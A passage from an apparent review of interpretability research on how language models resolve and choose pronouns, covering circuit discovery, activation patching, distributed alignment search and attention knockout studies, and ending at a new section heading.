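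Merging can also give the wrong list of components. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, describe two ways this happens. If a connection scores 100 at one position and −100 at another, the sum is zero and the connection seems useless. A connection with a small effect at many positions can also outrank one with a large effect at a single position.

They measured both effects in GPT-2 small on indirect object identification. Allowing scores of opposite sign to cancel changed 17.1% of the connections in the top 1%, whereas repeating the ranking on different data changed 3.9%. For the second effect, the figures were 17.5% and 3.6%. A head that acts only at a pronoun could drop out of the ranking in this way.

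Haklay and colleagues' solution builds on edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of replacing one connection's signal as

$$g(e) \approx (z^*_u - z_u)^{\top} \nabla_v M(x)$$

Here $z_u$ is the earlier component's normal output, $z^*_u$ is its output on a different prompt, and the gradient measures how sensitive the model's preference $M$ between two answers is to the later component's input. This formula works for two components at the same word. To score information that moves between words, the new method recalculates a head's output with the key or value of one earlier word replaced, then multiplies the change in output by the gradient at that output. The method therefore scores the connection from "herself" to the last word separately from the connection between "Anna" and the last word.

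Keeping the positions separate increases GPT-2 small's graph from about 32,000 connections to about 590,000 for a typical prompt. Sentences also differ in length, so the fifth word of one may not correspond to the fifth word of another. The researchers therefore divided each sentence into labelled spans, such as "pronoun" or "correct answer", and combined the scores for the same span across sentences. Claude 3.5 Sonnet could define these spans almost as well as people could, at least when it was also told which words most influenced the model being studied.

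The circuits that kept positions separate reproduced the models' behaviour with far fewer connections. This makes the method well suited to testing whether a model resolves a pronoun when it reads it or when a later prediction needs it, and one of the method's tests involved pronouns that the model had to read.

### WinoBias sentences

Haklay and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B on WinoBias, a collection of sentences for measuring gender bias in coreference. One of their prompts begins "The doctor offered apples to the nurse because she had too many of them" and ends with the unfinished sentence "The pronoun she refers to the". The next word should be "doctor", because the person offering apples is probably the one who has too many.

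When the right answer went against the stereotype, as it does here, Llama was correct 34.5% of the time and gave the stereotyped answer 64.8% of the time. When the researchers swapped the two occupations, so that "nurse" was correct, accuracy rose to 81.6%. They then looked for the circuit behind the biased answers, using only examples the model got wrong.

Small circuits often gave the right answer on these examples, even though the full model didn't. As the researchers added more connections, the circuits switched to the stereotyped answer. They suggest that some components affect both answers. Mathwin and Corlouer's circuit, which leaves out part of GPT-2, also chose better than the full model.

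The first "she" has its own span in the version that people designed, so the method scores the connections into and out of it. But Haklay and colleagues didn't analyse the individual components, so they have no finding about what the model does at the pronoun. If the model resolves the pronoun eagerly, there should be strong connections from the two occupations to the first "she", and from there towards the end of the prompt. If it resolves the pronoun lazily, the important connections should run from the occupations and the rest of the sentence to the words of the question, bypassing the first "she".

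Even then, the result would be hard to interpret, partly because the prompt repeats "she" in the question. A model that looked up the antecedent at the second "she" would be resolving a pronoun at its own position, but only after the question had made the answer necessary. A strong connection from "nurse" to the first "she" could also carry only the stereotype that nurses are women. To rule that out, the test would need two people whose occupations suggest the same gender.

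## Pronoun choice with several people in the text

The prompts used to study GPT-2's gender circuit mention one person, so the model only needs that person's gender to choose a pronoun. When a text mentions several people, the model also has to choose which person or group the next pronoun should refer to. Two studies from 2026 examine models' internal computations as they make this choice. The prompts in these studies already contain pronouns, so the results may also provide some evidence about how models read pronouns.

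### "Them" or "her"

After "When John saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", the next word could be "them" for both women or "her" for one of them. Dang and colleagues compared prompts like this with ones like "When John saw Mary and her bike, he waved at", where "them" would be odd because people don't wave at bikes. They generated 300 prompts of each kind, all with the same number of tokens.

They first used a separate set of about 350 prompts to measure how much more probable the plural pronoun was than the singular one. Their regression estimates of the difference were 0.33 for "Mary and David", 0.13 for "Mary and her brother" and −0.53 for "Mary and her bike". The singular was also more probable when "with" replaced "and", as in "Mary with David" (−0.34). People show similar preferences in psycholinguistic experiments.

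They then used activation patching, with the "bike" prompts as donors and the "sister" prompts as recipients, and replaced one component's output at one position at a time. The effect is the percentage change in the plural's probability:

$$M = 100 \times \frac{P_{\text{patched}} - P_{\text{original}}}{P_{\text{original}}}$$

If patching a head cut the probability of "them" from 0.6 to 0.3, $M$ would be −50. The researchers kept only the prompts where the model had predicted the plural. They also used path patching to isolate a component's direct effect on the output.

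In Qwen3-1.7B, layer 23 was the only layer whose attention directly affected the choice of pronoun. Working back from that layer, the researchers found three groups of attention heads.

| Group | Main heads | What they attend to |
|---|---|---|
| Pronoun Selection | Layer 23, heads 12 and 13 | From "at" to "Mary" and "sister", or mainly to "Mary" in the bike prompts |
| Plurality Formation | Layer 17, head 9, and others in layers 15 to 21 | From "at" to all of "Mary and her sister", but only as far as "her" in the bike prompts |
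| Pronoun Interpretation | Layer 13, head 6 | From "he" to "John" and from "her" to "Mary" |

The more the Pronoun Selection heads attended to "sister" relative to "Mary", the more the model preferred the plural, with correlations of 0.78 and 0.77 for the two heads. To find out what controls this attention, Dang and colleagues patched the heads' queries, keys and values separately. Replacing the query at "at" had no effect, while replacing the keys and values at the second entity sharply reduced the plural's probability. So the heads use much the same query in both prompts, and the choice of pronoun depends on the keys and values at "sister" or "bike".

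This result doesn't show that the model had already marked Mary and her sister as a group before it reached "at". "Sister" and "bike" are different words, so their keys and values would differ anyway, and a head that attends to any person would produce the same result even if the model hadn't formed a group. Comparing "Mary and her sister" with "Mary with her sister" would be fairer, because the last word is the same and any difference in its vector must come from the words before it. The researchers did use prompts of that kind, but the replacement value vector they describe comes from the bike prompts.

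The explanation of the Plurality Formation heads has a similar problem. These heads affect the value vector at "sister", which the Pronoun Selection heads read. But the attention pattern meant to explain this is the one from "at", and nothing a head writes at "at" can reach the earlier word "sister". The relevant pattern would be the one from "sister" itself.

### The "Pronoun Interpretation" head

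Head 6 of layer 13 is the most relevant to how the model reads pronouns. When Dang and colleagues added "them" to the end of the prompt, the head attended from "them" to all of "Mary and her sister", most strongly to "sister" and "and". They suggest that the head maps coreference by attending from each mention to earlier mentions of the same entity.

The researchers patched positions from the last token, "at", back to the word that differed between the prompts. They found considerable effects only at those two positions, and say that all their findings come from patching there. The 25% of the probability difference that they attribute to this head therefore reflects its output at the last token or the changed word, not at "he" or "her".

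The prompts couldn't have shown whether the head copies a person's identity to a pronoun. "Her" comes before "sister" or "bike", so its vector is the same in both prompts and patching it changes nothing. "He" comes after the changed word, but it refers to John in both prompts, so a patch wouldn't bring in information about a different person. In the prompts that contain "with", "her" still refers to Mary.

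To test whether the head copies the antecedent's identity, a researcher would need to change the antecedent. They could save the head's output at "he" in "When Peter saw Mary and her sister, he waved at", insert it into the prompt about John, and ask the model who waved. If the model became more likely to answer "Peter", the head would have copied something specific to him.

Dang and colleagues report that the circuit generalizes to Qwen3-0.6B and GPT-2 medium. They show attention patterns for all three groups of heads in Qwen3-0.6B, but in GPT-2 medium only for the Pronoun Selection and Plurality Formation heads, not for a Pronoun Interpretation head. The GPT-2 medium replication therefore supports their account of how a model chooses a pronoun but provides no evidence about how it interprets one.

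### Reusing a person's pronoun

The other study, *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* by Katharina Trinley and colleagues, is about how models keep track of which pronoun goes with which person. For example, if a text reads "The technician thought that they were late. The customer felt fine; she had slept well. The technician said that", the next pronoun should be "they".

*Robust Pronoun Fidelity with English LLMs* (Gautam, Bingert and colleagues, 2024) introduced this task and RUFF, a dataset of over 5 million such texts. The dataset covers 60 occupations, with up to five sentences about the other person between the introduction and the gap. Two people who each filled in 600 gaps were right 99.8% of the time. Across 37 model versions with up to 70 billion parameters, adding a single sentence with another person's pronoun lowered accuracy by 34 percentage points on average.

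In most errors, the model either repeated the other person's pronoun or used the one it preferred for the occupation when given no context. These two kinds accounted for 74–93% of errors, excluding cases where the two pronouns were the same. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) also found that when a prompt contained a pronoun for someone else, that pronoun predicted the model's choice better than stereotypes about the role did.

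If a model recorded at the first "they" that it refers to the technician, and relied on that record later, adding a sentence about a customer should lower its accuracy only slightly. The drop in accuracy is therefore evidence against reliable eager resolution, but weak evidence, because the model might have stored the right link and still predicted the more recent pronoun. Stable accuracy would also be hard to interpret, because the first pronoun in a RUFF text is always the right answer and a model could score well by repeating it.

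### Binding, recency and stereotype

Trinley and colleagues tested three ways a model might choose a pronoun. With group binding, the model retrieves the technician together with the pronoun used for them in the text, and produces "they". With recency, it repeats the latest pronoun, "she". With stereotype, it uses the pronoun it associates with technicians, which is "he" for most models.

The researchers tested ten models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and OLMo families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, on texts with at most one distracting sentence. Each text appeared in a multiple-choice question that listed "he", "she" and "they" as options. The prompt ended with the word "Response", and the researchers took the most probable of the three pronouns at that point as the model's choice.

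They looked for the mechanisms using distributed alignment search (DAS), a method from Geiger, Wu and colleagues' *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023). Activation patching normally replaces a whole vector, but DAS tries to replace only the part that carries one variable, such as the pronoun the text gives the technician.

That part may be spread over all the numbers in the vector, so DAS first learns a rotation $R$ that collects it into a few coordinates. Let $h_b$ be the vector from the text being changed, called the base, and $h_s$ the vector from another text, the source. The new vector is

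$$h^* = R^{-1}\left(P_0 R h_b + P_1 R h_s\right)$$

where $P_1$ keeps the coordinates to be copied from the source and $P_0$ keeps the rest from the base. The inverse rotation then turns the result back into a vector the model can use.

Geiger and colleagues use a tiny network to illustrate why a rotation is needed. The network outputs "true" only when both inputs are 1. It rotates the two inputs by 20° and checks whether the resulting numbers add up to more than 1.8. These numbers are −0.34 and 0.94 for the base input (0, 1), and 0.60 and 1.28 for the source input (1, 1).

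Suppose we want to change only the first input from 0 to 1, which should make the output true. If we copy the first internal number from the source, the total is 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, and the output stays false. If we undo the rotation first, the vectors are (0, 1) and (1, 1) again. Copying the first coordinate then gives (1, 1), and rotating this vector forward gives a total of 1.88, so the output is true.

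The right rotation in a language model isn't known in advance, so DAS searches for it by gradient descent. It keeps the model fixed and adjusts $R$ until the patched model gives the answer that the hypothesis predicts. If the base uses "they" for the technician and the source uses "she", then under the binding hypothesis, copying the right part from the source should change the answer to "she". The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of pairs on which the patched model gives the predicted answer. Trinley and colleagues used a version from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) that also learns how many coordinates to copy.

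They built three datasets of 14,400 items each. Each dataset is meant to isolate one mechanism by having the other two give the same pronoun for the source. They trained on 80% of the items and tested on the rest. In the table, the first two columns of figures show how often the unpatched model chose the right pronoun, and the last three show each mechanism's DAS score on the dataset meant to isolate it. All figures are percentages.

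| Model | One person | Two people | Binding | Recency | Stereotype |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83.2 | 51.2 | 75 | 80 | 58 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 55.4 | 42.8 | 79 | 89 | 38 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 69.6 | 46.0 | 75 | 84 | 69 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 71.4 | 63.6 | 76 | 78 | 89 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 93.6 | 80.4 | 52 | 70 | 60 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 52.4 | 43.2 | 93 | 87 | 95 |

The DAS scores for binding don't track how well the models do the task. Gemma was the best of the six at keeping the pronouns apart but had the lowest binding score, while Qwen had the highest binding score and was among the worst at the task. The datasets also don't isolate the mechanisms very well. On the binding dataset, the part of Qwen's vector trained for stereotype scored 100%, higher than the part trained for binding.

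One possible reason is that each source text in the printed examples contains only one pronoun, so the technician's pronoun is also the most recent. In two of the three datasets, the example source has a recency label that doesn't match any pronoun in the text.

The researchers also tested each learned rotation on the other datasets. In Gemma, the recency rotation scored 99% on one dataset but 12% and 0% on the other two. The binding and stereotype rotations, by contrast, tended to do well or badly on the same datasets, so they may pick out much the same part of the vector.

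### How much a DAS score can show

A high DAS score can come partly from the training. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS with copying the whole vector, which involves no training. In a small Qwen model judging movie reviews, replacing one learned direction just before the output moved the answer three times as far as copying the whole vector did. DAS also produced effects at places inside models where copying the whole vector had no significant effect. The excess came largely from the cross-entropy training objective, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. Trinley and colleagues used the same objective and report no such comparison for their DAS scores.

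Geiger and colleagues tested whether DAS could find a mechanism in an untrained network with random weights. It couldn't in a small network, but its score rose when the hidden layer was far larger than the input. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) reports a more serious version of this problem. If researchers replace the rotations with sufficiently complex nonlinear maps, they can get a near-perfect match even for models that can't do the task. Rotations are much more limited, so this result doesn't directly undermine the pronoun study.

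Even a genuine match may not show that the model represents a relation between two words. Geiger and colleagues found a part of BERT's vector that appeared to represent whether one word entails another, as "dog" entails "mammal", with a score of 100%. They then trained a second rotation inside that part and found that it could be split almost perfectly into the identities of the two words, so what looked like a relation was just the two words stored separately. Trinley and colleagues don't report this second step, so their binding result could also come from a part that stores "technician" and "they" but not the link between them.

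The position of the intervention matters most for deciding between the eager and lazy accounts. The researchers applied DAS only at the response position, when the model was about to answer. Under either account, the model should have retrieved the technician's pronoun by then, so a score at that position can't show whether the model linked the pronoun to the technician when it read the first "they".

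### A mixture of the three mechanisms

No single mechanism explained the models' choices, so Trinley and colleagues combined them. They copied the whole vector at the response position from source texts into base texts and recorded the resulting probabilities of "he", "she" and "they". They then fitted a simple formula to those probabilities. If binding predicts the pronoun $g$, recency $r$ and stereotype $s$, the score for each possible answer $a$ is

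$$\text{score}(a) = w_G\,\mathbf{1}\{a=g\} + w_R[r]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=r\} + w_S[s]\,\mathbf{1}\{a=s\}$$

Each $\mathbf{1}$ equals 1 if its condition is true and 0 otherwise. For example, if the weights are 0.5 for binding, 1.5 for recency and 1 for stereotype, then in the technician text "they" scores 0.5, "she" 1.5 and "he" 1. A softmax turns these scores into probabilities of about 19% for "they", 51% for "she" and 31% for "he".

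The paper says the mixture accounts for 91–99.5% of model behaviour. This figure is Jensen–Shannon similarity, which measures how close two probability distributions are, with 100% for identical ones. It doesn't measure how often the mixture predicts the model's choice, and it can be high even when the two distributions favour different answers. If a model gave "he", "she" and "they" probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%, and the mixture predicted 30%, 50% and 20%, the similarity would be about 96%.

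Comparing mixtures with and without a mechanism is more informative. Removing binding changed the similarity very little: it stayed at 91.5% in Qwen2.5-7B and rose from 95.3% to 97.5% in OLMo-2-13B. Removing both recency and stereotype usually lowered the similarity most, to 70% in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers conclude that the models rely mainly on recency and stereotype and that binding contributes little.

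That conclusion is too strong for at least one model. When a text used "they" for the first person and another pronoun for the second, Gemma-2-9B correctly chose "they" 81.1% of the time. Recency would give the wrong answer in all of these texts, and without context Gemma preferred "he" or "she" for the occupations. Something else must have led it to "they", whether binding or a preference for the first pronoun in the text. The formula also gives recency and stereotype a separate weight for each pronoun but binding only one weight, so binding is less able to improve the fit.

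### The heads that copy the pronoun

Trinley and colleagues looked for two kinds of attention heads that could carry the pronoun to the end of the prompt. Concept-copying heads would retrieve the occupation and its pronoun as a unit, which both binding and stereotype would use. Token-copying heads would repeat the most recent pronoun.

They used texts in which the technician is "he" and the customer is "she", with the sentences about them in either order. For concept copying, they took a head's output at the last position in the technician-first run and patched it into the customer-first run. A head scored highly if this made "he" more likely, so high scores identify heads that raise the probability of "he" more when the technician comes first. A head that always retrieves the technician's pronoun would produce "he" in both runs, so patching it should change nothing.

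The test for token copying has a similar problem, at least as the paper describes it. The patched output comes from a text in which "he" is the latest pronoun, but the score measures how much more likely "she" becomes. A head that copied the latest pronoun would make "she" less likely.

Removing the heads gives better evidence that they matter, regardless of what they copy. The researchers set the heads' outputs at the last position to zero and tested the models on 50 new texts. Besides the large drops in the two smaller OLMo models, accuracy fell from 88% to 30% in Qwen2.5-7B when they removed 29 concept-copying heads. Removing 29 random heads lowered it by 7 points. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing the identified heads had no more effect than removing random ones.

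The paper describes the token-copying route as spread over many heads, but in Qwen2.5-7B, removing just one head raised accuracy from 46% to 90%. Removing 21 heads in Llama-3.1-8B also raised accuracy. The paper reports a gain of 40 points for that model, but the accuracies it gives, 48% before and 76% after, differ by 28.

The Qwen result shows that a model can answer wrongly even when the technician's correct pronoun is still recoverable. One head's output was enough to keep the model from choosing it. The drop in accuracy on RUFF is therefore weaker evidence against eager resolution.

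### Where could the technician's pronoun be stored?

In "The technician thought that they", causal masking prevents the vector at "technician" from containing anything about "they". If the model stores the two as a unit, it must do so at "they" or a later word. Storing the unit at "they" would be a form of eager resolution, because the vector there would record that the pronoun refers to the technician.

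Research on other kinds of text makes this plausible. *Mixing Mechanisms* describes earlier findings that models collect information about a group of entities at the last one mentioned, such as "tea" in "Tim loves tea". In the technician's group, the last one mentioned would be "they". But the model could also combine the information at a later word, such as the full stop or the second "technician".

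At the end of the prompt, the model may instead find the first "technician" and then look for a pronoun shortly after it, without having stored a unit. This would be lazy resolution, and the vector at "they" would only need to record the word and its position.

We can't tell from the head analysis which of these happens. Trinley and colleagues patched and removed head outputs only at the last position, and they report neither attention weights nor which words the heads copied from. A concept-copying head could have copied from the first "they", the second "technician" or even the "they" in the list of options. The idea that these heads retrieve a stored unit comes from an analogy with heads that copy whole multi-token words. The inference about where such a unit would have to be is sound, but the study doesn't establish that the model stores one.

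Models like BERT can attend to text on both sides of a word, and they cope much better with distractors than decoder-only models do. With five distracting sentences, Gautam and colleagues found that MosaicBERT, a 137-million-parameter relative of BERT, was right 87% of the time, compared with 37% for Llama-2-70B. They suggest that attending in both directions may help a model connect the two mentions of a person. But they also think training on next-token prediction may make decoder-only models favour recent pronouns, and the comparison can't separate these explanations.

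A more direct test would be to block attention from the first "they" to "technician" and see whether the model still reuses the right pronoun.

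## Interventions at the pronoun position

If a model stores a pronoun's antecedent at the pronoun and uses it later, changing the vector there should change how the model interprets the text. *Causal interventions expose implicit situation models for commonsense language understanding* (Yamakoshi, McClelland and colleagues, 2023) reports the most detailed experiment of this kind, using Winograd sentences. However, the models it tested read in both directions and their input did not include the pronoun, so the results provide little evidence about models that read from left to right.

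### Winograd pairs with a hidden pronoun

In "Paul tried to call George but he wasn't successful", "he" refers to Paul. Changing "successful" to "available" makes "he" refer to George. The researchers replaced "he" with a mask and compared the probabilities that a model gave to "Paul" and "George" there. They used 200 sentence pairs like this one, 38 from the Winograd Schema Challenge and 162 from Winogrande, a larger collection written by crowd workers.

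They scored the models in two ways. The strict test requires a model to prefer the right name in both sentences of a pair, so a model that ignores the changed word scores 0%. The weak test only requires the changed word to shift the model's preference in the right direction, which happens half the time by chance. The last column gives strict scores for a version of the pairs in which grammar alone identifies the referent. All figures are percentages. RoBERTa and ALBERT are variants of BERT.

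| | Strict | Weak | Strict, grammar only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT base | 11.0 | 59.5 | 81.5 |
| RoBERTa large | 12.5 | 70.0 | 64.0 |
| ALBERT xxlarge | 31.5 | 81.5 | 88.5 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 51.0 | – | – |
| GPT-4, reasoning step by step | 67.3 | – | – |
| People | 94.1 | – | – |

GPT-4 reads from left to right, so the researchers gave it the full sentence followed by a question about who the pronoun meant. They had no access to its internal vectors. They concentrated on the largest ALBERT model, which did best among the open models. This ALBERT model has 12 layers of 64 heads, and all layers share the same weights, so head 8 is the same component in every layer.

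### Swapping vectors between the two sentences

The researchers then used interchange interventions, a form of activation patching. They ran ALBERT on one sentence of a pair, replaced the vector at one word after one layer with the vector from the other sentence, and measured how far the model's preference moved:

$$E = \frac{y_{\text{before}}}{y_{\text{after}}}, \qquad y = \frac{p(\text{Paul})}{p(\text{George})}$$

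Suppose the model gives "Paul" a probability of 0.30 and "George" 0.10 in the "successful" sentence, so $y = 0.30/0.10 = 3$. If a vector from the "available" sentence changes these to 0.10 and 0.20, $y$ falls to 0.5 and $E = 3/0.5 = 6$. An $E$ of 1 means the swap had no effect. They took the logarithm of $E$ and averaged it over both directions of the swap.

The main results cover only the pairs that ALBERT got right on the strict test in both the original and the grammar-only version. Judging by the test statistics, there were 58 such pairs out of 200, so the experiment describes how the model succeeds on a minority of the sentences.

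Swaps at the changed word in an early layer had a large effect, because the sentences differ only in that word. This effect began to fade around layer 9. Swaps at the mask had a significant effect from layer 6, swaps at the other words from layer 7, and swaps at the two names from layer 9. In layer 11, the last layer counting from zero, swaps at the names still had a larger effect than swaps at the mask.

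So information about "successful" spreads from the end of the sentence to other words, including the names, before the model gives its answer. In the sentence about Paul and George, some of the earliest effects were at "tried to call" and at a comma. Yamakoshi and colleagues say the other words receive the information before the mask does, but in their own significance tests the mask comes one layer earlier, so the order is uncertain.

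### The heads that carry the information

To find the heads responsible, the researchers swapped the output of one head at a time, and then its queries, keys and values separately. After correction for multiple tests, 23 of the 64 heads had a significant effect in at least one layer and at one kind of word. The table shows five that they chose as representative.

| Head | Apparent role | Layer of the reported test |
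|---|---|---|
| 11 | Copies information from the changed word to other words | 6 |
| 8 | Copies information from the changed word to other words | 10 |
| 45 | Adds the information to the two names | 8 |
| 53 | Adds the information to the two names | 11 |
| 60 | Attends from the mask to one of the names | 11 |

Head 60 selects the final answer. Swapping its keys at the names changed the answer, so the vectors at "Paul" and "George" determine which name the mask attends to. The model seems to label the names first, using "successful" or "available", and the mask then attends to the name with the right label. The reported layers don't follow this order exactly, since head 8 was tested at a later layer than head 45, possibly because a head with the same weights in every layer can act several times.

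Yamakoshi and colleagues acknowledge that testing heads one at a time can miss those that compensate for each other. The method also counts heads that have an effect only in combination as separate contributions.

### Grammar as a control

The same heads might resolve any pronoun, whatever the clue. To check this, the researchers changed one name to a plural and hid the informative word, as in "They tried to call George but [mask] weren't [mask]". The word "weren't" is enough to identify "They", while "wasn't" would identify George.

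In these sentences, the information took a shorter route. From about layer 7, swaps at the mask had the largest effect, while swaps at the names and most other words had little. In the example about Paul and George, head 8 mainly carried information directly from the verb to the mask. When a sentence had both kinds of clue, swaps at the mask again had the largest effect from the same layer.

The largest RoBERTa model showed a similar pattern. In the smaller models, information from the changed word still reached the mask, but without passing through the names.

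Yamakoshi and colleagues also replaced the informative word with a synonym, such as "accessible" for "available". Swapping vectors between the original sentence and the synonym version had no significant effect at any layer, so the earlier effects didn't come merely from changing a word.

They suggest that the longer route may involve a situation model, a representation of things a text implies without stating them. For example, it might include whether an attempt to call someone succeeded and whether that person was available. But a language model could also get the right answer from simple associations between words. For instance, "pie" fits better than "boat" as the subject of "was tasty" in almost any story.

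To look for such shortcuts, the researchers compared the embedding of the changed word with those of the two candidates. Picking the more similar candidate gave the right answers for only 9 or 10 of the 63 pairs that ALBERT got right in the original version, depending on the similarity measure. That rules out the crudest shortcuts, but a model can learn associations in its later layers that don't show up as similar embeddings.

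### Why this doesn't show eager resolution

The mask stands where the pronoun would be, but it is also where the model has to produce the answer, so information about the antecedent should reach it under both the eager and the lazy accounts. Swapping the mask's vector after the last layer would have to carry over the whole answer, because the model computes its prediction from that vector.

The model's input also never contains "he". The model fills a gap with a name, which is closer to choosing a referring expression than to interpreting one.

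The route through the names depends on attention in both directions. ALBERT can copy information from "successful" back to "Paul", but causal masking prevents this in a decoder-only model, so the vectors at "Paul", "George" and "he" are the same in both sentences. Patching "he" from one sentence into the other would therefore change nothing, whether or not the model normally stores antecedents at pronouns.

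In a fair test for decoder-only models, the informative word must come before the pronoun. Leon Villagra, Simovic and Chambers (2025) used such sentences in *The emergence of flexible perspective reasoning in large language models*. In "Mary asked her daughter Sally if she understood the assignment", people overwhelmingly take "she" to be Sally. If "tutor" replaces "daughter", they prefer Mary. Leon Villagra and colleagues looked for the layers that affect a model's interpretation, then perturbed the activations there to test whether those layers mattered.

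Their published abstract doesn't name the models, identify which words' activations they changed or give any numbers, so we can't tell from it whether the pronoun's vector mattered. But their sentences would suit a patching test well. The vector at "she" can differ between the two versions, and a later question about who was supposed to understand the assignment could show whether the model uses that difference.

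### Pronoun biases in English and French

Schulz's *(Where) do LLMs learn cross-linguistic pronoun biases?* also studied ambiguous pronouns, but measured each layer without changing it. It used sentences like "The pilot saw the engineer before he went home". English speakers tend to read "he" as the pilot, the subject, while French speakers tend to read the equivalent pronoun as the engineer, the object.

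Schulz gave 16 sentences of this type in each language to English BERT and its French relative CamemBERT. In each of the models' 12 layers, she measured how similar the pronoun's vector was to the vectors of the subject and the object. She subtracted the similarity to the subject from the similarity to the object, and correlated the difference with how often people had chosen the object.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
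|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.06 | 0.41 | −0.07 | −0.12 | −0.43 | 0.32 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.73 | −0.05 |

The high values in layers 9 to 11 would fit a model that works out the likely referent in its upper layers. Schulz notes that the match disappears in the last layer, where both models lean towards the object, and suggests that other constraints interfere there.

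But each correlation appears to combine both languages, with only one model per language. French speakers chose the object more often, so if CamemBERT's vectors lean towards the object more than BERT's do for any reason, the correlation will be positive. A difference in the opposite direction would make it negative, as in layer 7, where the correlation is −0.43 and statistically significant. The correlation of 0.50 in layer 1 is also suspicious, because a model can hardly have worked out who did what after one layer. Correlations within each language would show whether the models' vectors follow people's choices from sentence to sentence.

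### Direct tests in decoder-only models

A limited search found no published experiment that clearly runs any of four direct tests on a decoder-only model reading a pronoun: patching the pronoun's vector, ablating it, blocking attention between the pronoun and its antecedent, or testing whether the model can recall facts about someone from a pronoun that refers to them.

Some studies have come close. Vig and colleagues changed where GPT-2's attention heads attended at "she", but they didn't block the link to the antecedent. Dang and colleagues patched attention heads, and *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* removed them. But both studies measured which pronoun the model chose next.

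Ablation means removing information from a vector. Setting the whole vector at "herself" to zero would probably make even a model that resolves the pronoun later fail, because it still needs the information that the word was a reflexive. It would be better to replace the vector with the average of the vectors at "herself" in many sentences with different antecedents. The average keeps what these vectors have in common, such as gender and grammatical role, but largely removes what is specific to Anna or Maria. If the model could still predict who was blamed, it wouldn't need an identity stored at that position.

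The translation experiments by Mąka and colleagues also test whether a model choosing the German pronoun for "it" gets information about the antecedent from the vector at the English "it". In OPUS-MT, several heads attended from the German pronoun's position to "it", but changing that attention affected accuracy for only two of the most prominent ones. In NLLB-200, it had little or no effect for most of the heads with this pattern. This suggests that the English pronoun isn't the main source of the answer, although it couldn't supply the German noun's gender in any case.

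### Blocking attention to a name

The closest knockout experiment in a decoder-only model concerns names. *Late Attention Layers Alone Can Copy Entity Tokens* used Qwen3-8B and prompts such as "My friend is Einstein. What is my friend's name?" The researchers stopped the other words in the prompt from attending to the name, but let the last position, where the model answers, attend to everything.

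The usual knockout redistributes the blocked attention among the other words. If a head gives "Anna" 95% of its attention, blocking that word makes the other words' weights 20 times as large, and the model might fail for that reason alone. The Qwen researchers instead calculated all the weights first and then set the name's weight to zero, which leaves the others unchanged in that step.

Almost half of the answers then named the right person in different words, such as "George" for "Orwell". In two of the five types of prompt, the model often gave a wrong name or no name. The last position now attended less to the name in the late layers. When the researchers restored that attention, almost all the answers were about the right person again. Allowing the other words to attend to the name in just two layers, such as layers 5 and 6, also helped substantially.

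Suppose a future knockout blocks attention from "herself" to "Anna", and the model gets worse at identifying who was blamed. The model may store Anna's identity at "herself", or the pronoun may only help the last position attend to "Anna". Restoring the last position's attention to "Anna" while keeping the block at "herself" would help distinguish these explanations.

The study also looked at which words stored enough information for the model to recover the name. A phrase such as "a physicist" sometimes stored enough to recover Einstein's name, but "a human" and "an athlete" did not. A pronoun describes a person about as vaguely as "a human" does, so this result slightly favours the lazy account. But grammar links a pronoun to its antecedent more closely than it links most words to a name, so the result may not apply to pronouns.

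### Replacing names with pronouns

Researchers can also change the text the model reads. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, studied how well GPT-2's surprisal predicts the time people take to read each word. Surprisal is the negative logarithm of a word's probability, so it is high for unexpected words. Beyond about 20 tokens, giving GPT-2 more of the preceding text generally improved the reading-time predictions, which were best with roughly 500 to 1,000 tokens.

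Replacing repeated mentions of people and things with pronouns shrank the benefit of the longer context by about 20% to 40%, substantially more than a baseline change to the text did. If GPT-2 recovered everything about the antecedent at each pronoun, replacing a name with "she" should reduce that benefit only slightly. However, the replacements can make a text ambiguous even for a perfect reader, and "she" omits the description in a phrase like "the poor girl". The reading times came from people who had read the original text, so the result measures how useful the names were more than how GPT-2 resolves pronouns.

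### Recalling facts about an unnamed person

Research on factual recall gives a better reason to think a model could resolve a pronoun where it appears. *Hopping Too Late* (2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". Like a pronoun, "the performer of Imagine" refers to someone without naming him. In the early layers, the vector at "Imagine" came to encode John Lennon. The middle layers moved information to the last position, and the later layers produced "Yoko Ono" there.

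*CaKE* (2025) describes a similar route and tests its last part by patching. Replacing the representation of the intermediate person or thing at the last position changed the final answer to match in 85% of cases in Llama-3-8B. Replacing the representation of the relation, such as "spouse", did so in 56%. This result is compatible with both accounts of pronouns, because the model needs the information at the last position.

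The order of these steps is disputed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) proposes that shallow layers may already recall entities from later steps, and that the model then selects the answer from what it has recalled. If so, finding John Lennon at "Imagine" doesn't necessarily mean that the model has completed one step and is ready to start the next. The model might also associate "Imagine" with Lennon in any sentence, whereas "she" isn't tied to a particular woman, so the model has to get her identity from the text.

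A factual question would still be a good test of pronouns, because the model could answer it without copying a name. For example, a researcher could use "Marie Curie said that Frida Kahlo had blamed herself. The one who got the blame was born in", where the answer is Mexico, and the same text with the names swapped, where the answer is Poland. Patching "herself" from the first text into the second should move an eager model's answer towards Mexico. If the answer still moved when the later words couldn't attend to either name, the vector at "herself" would probably contain enough to identify Kahlo.

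## Retrieving an entity only when a prediction needs it

Models often leave information about a person or thing at the word that introduced it, and retrieve that information when a prediction depends on it. Most of the evidence comes from texts that repeat a name or a label such as "Box 1". These results are only indirect evidence about pronouns, because a repeated name's embedding already identifies the person or thing, while for a pronoun the model has to get the antecedent's identity from another word.

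### Indirect object identification

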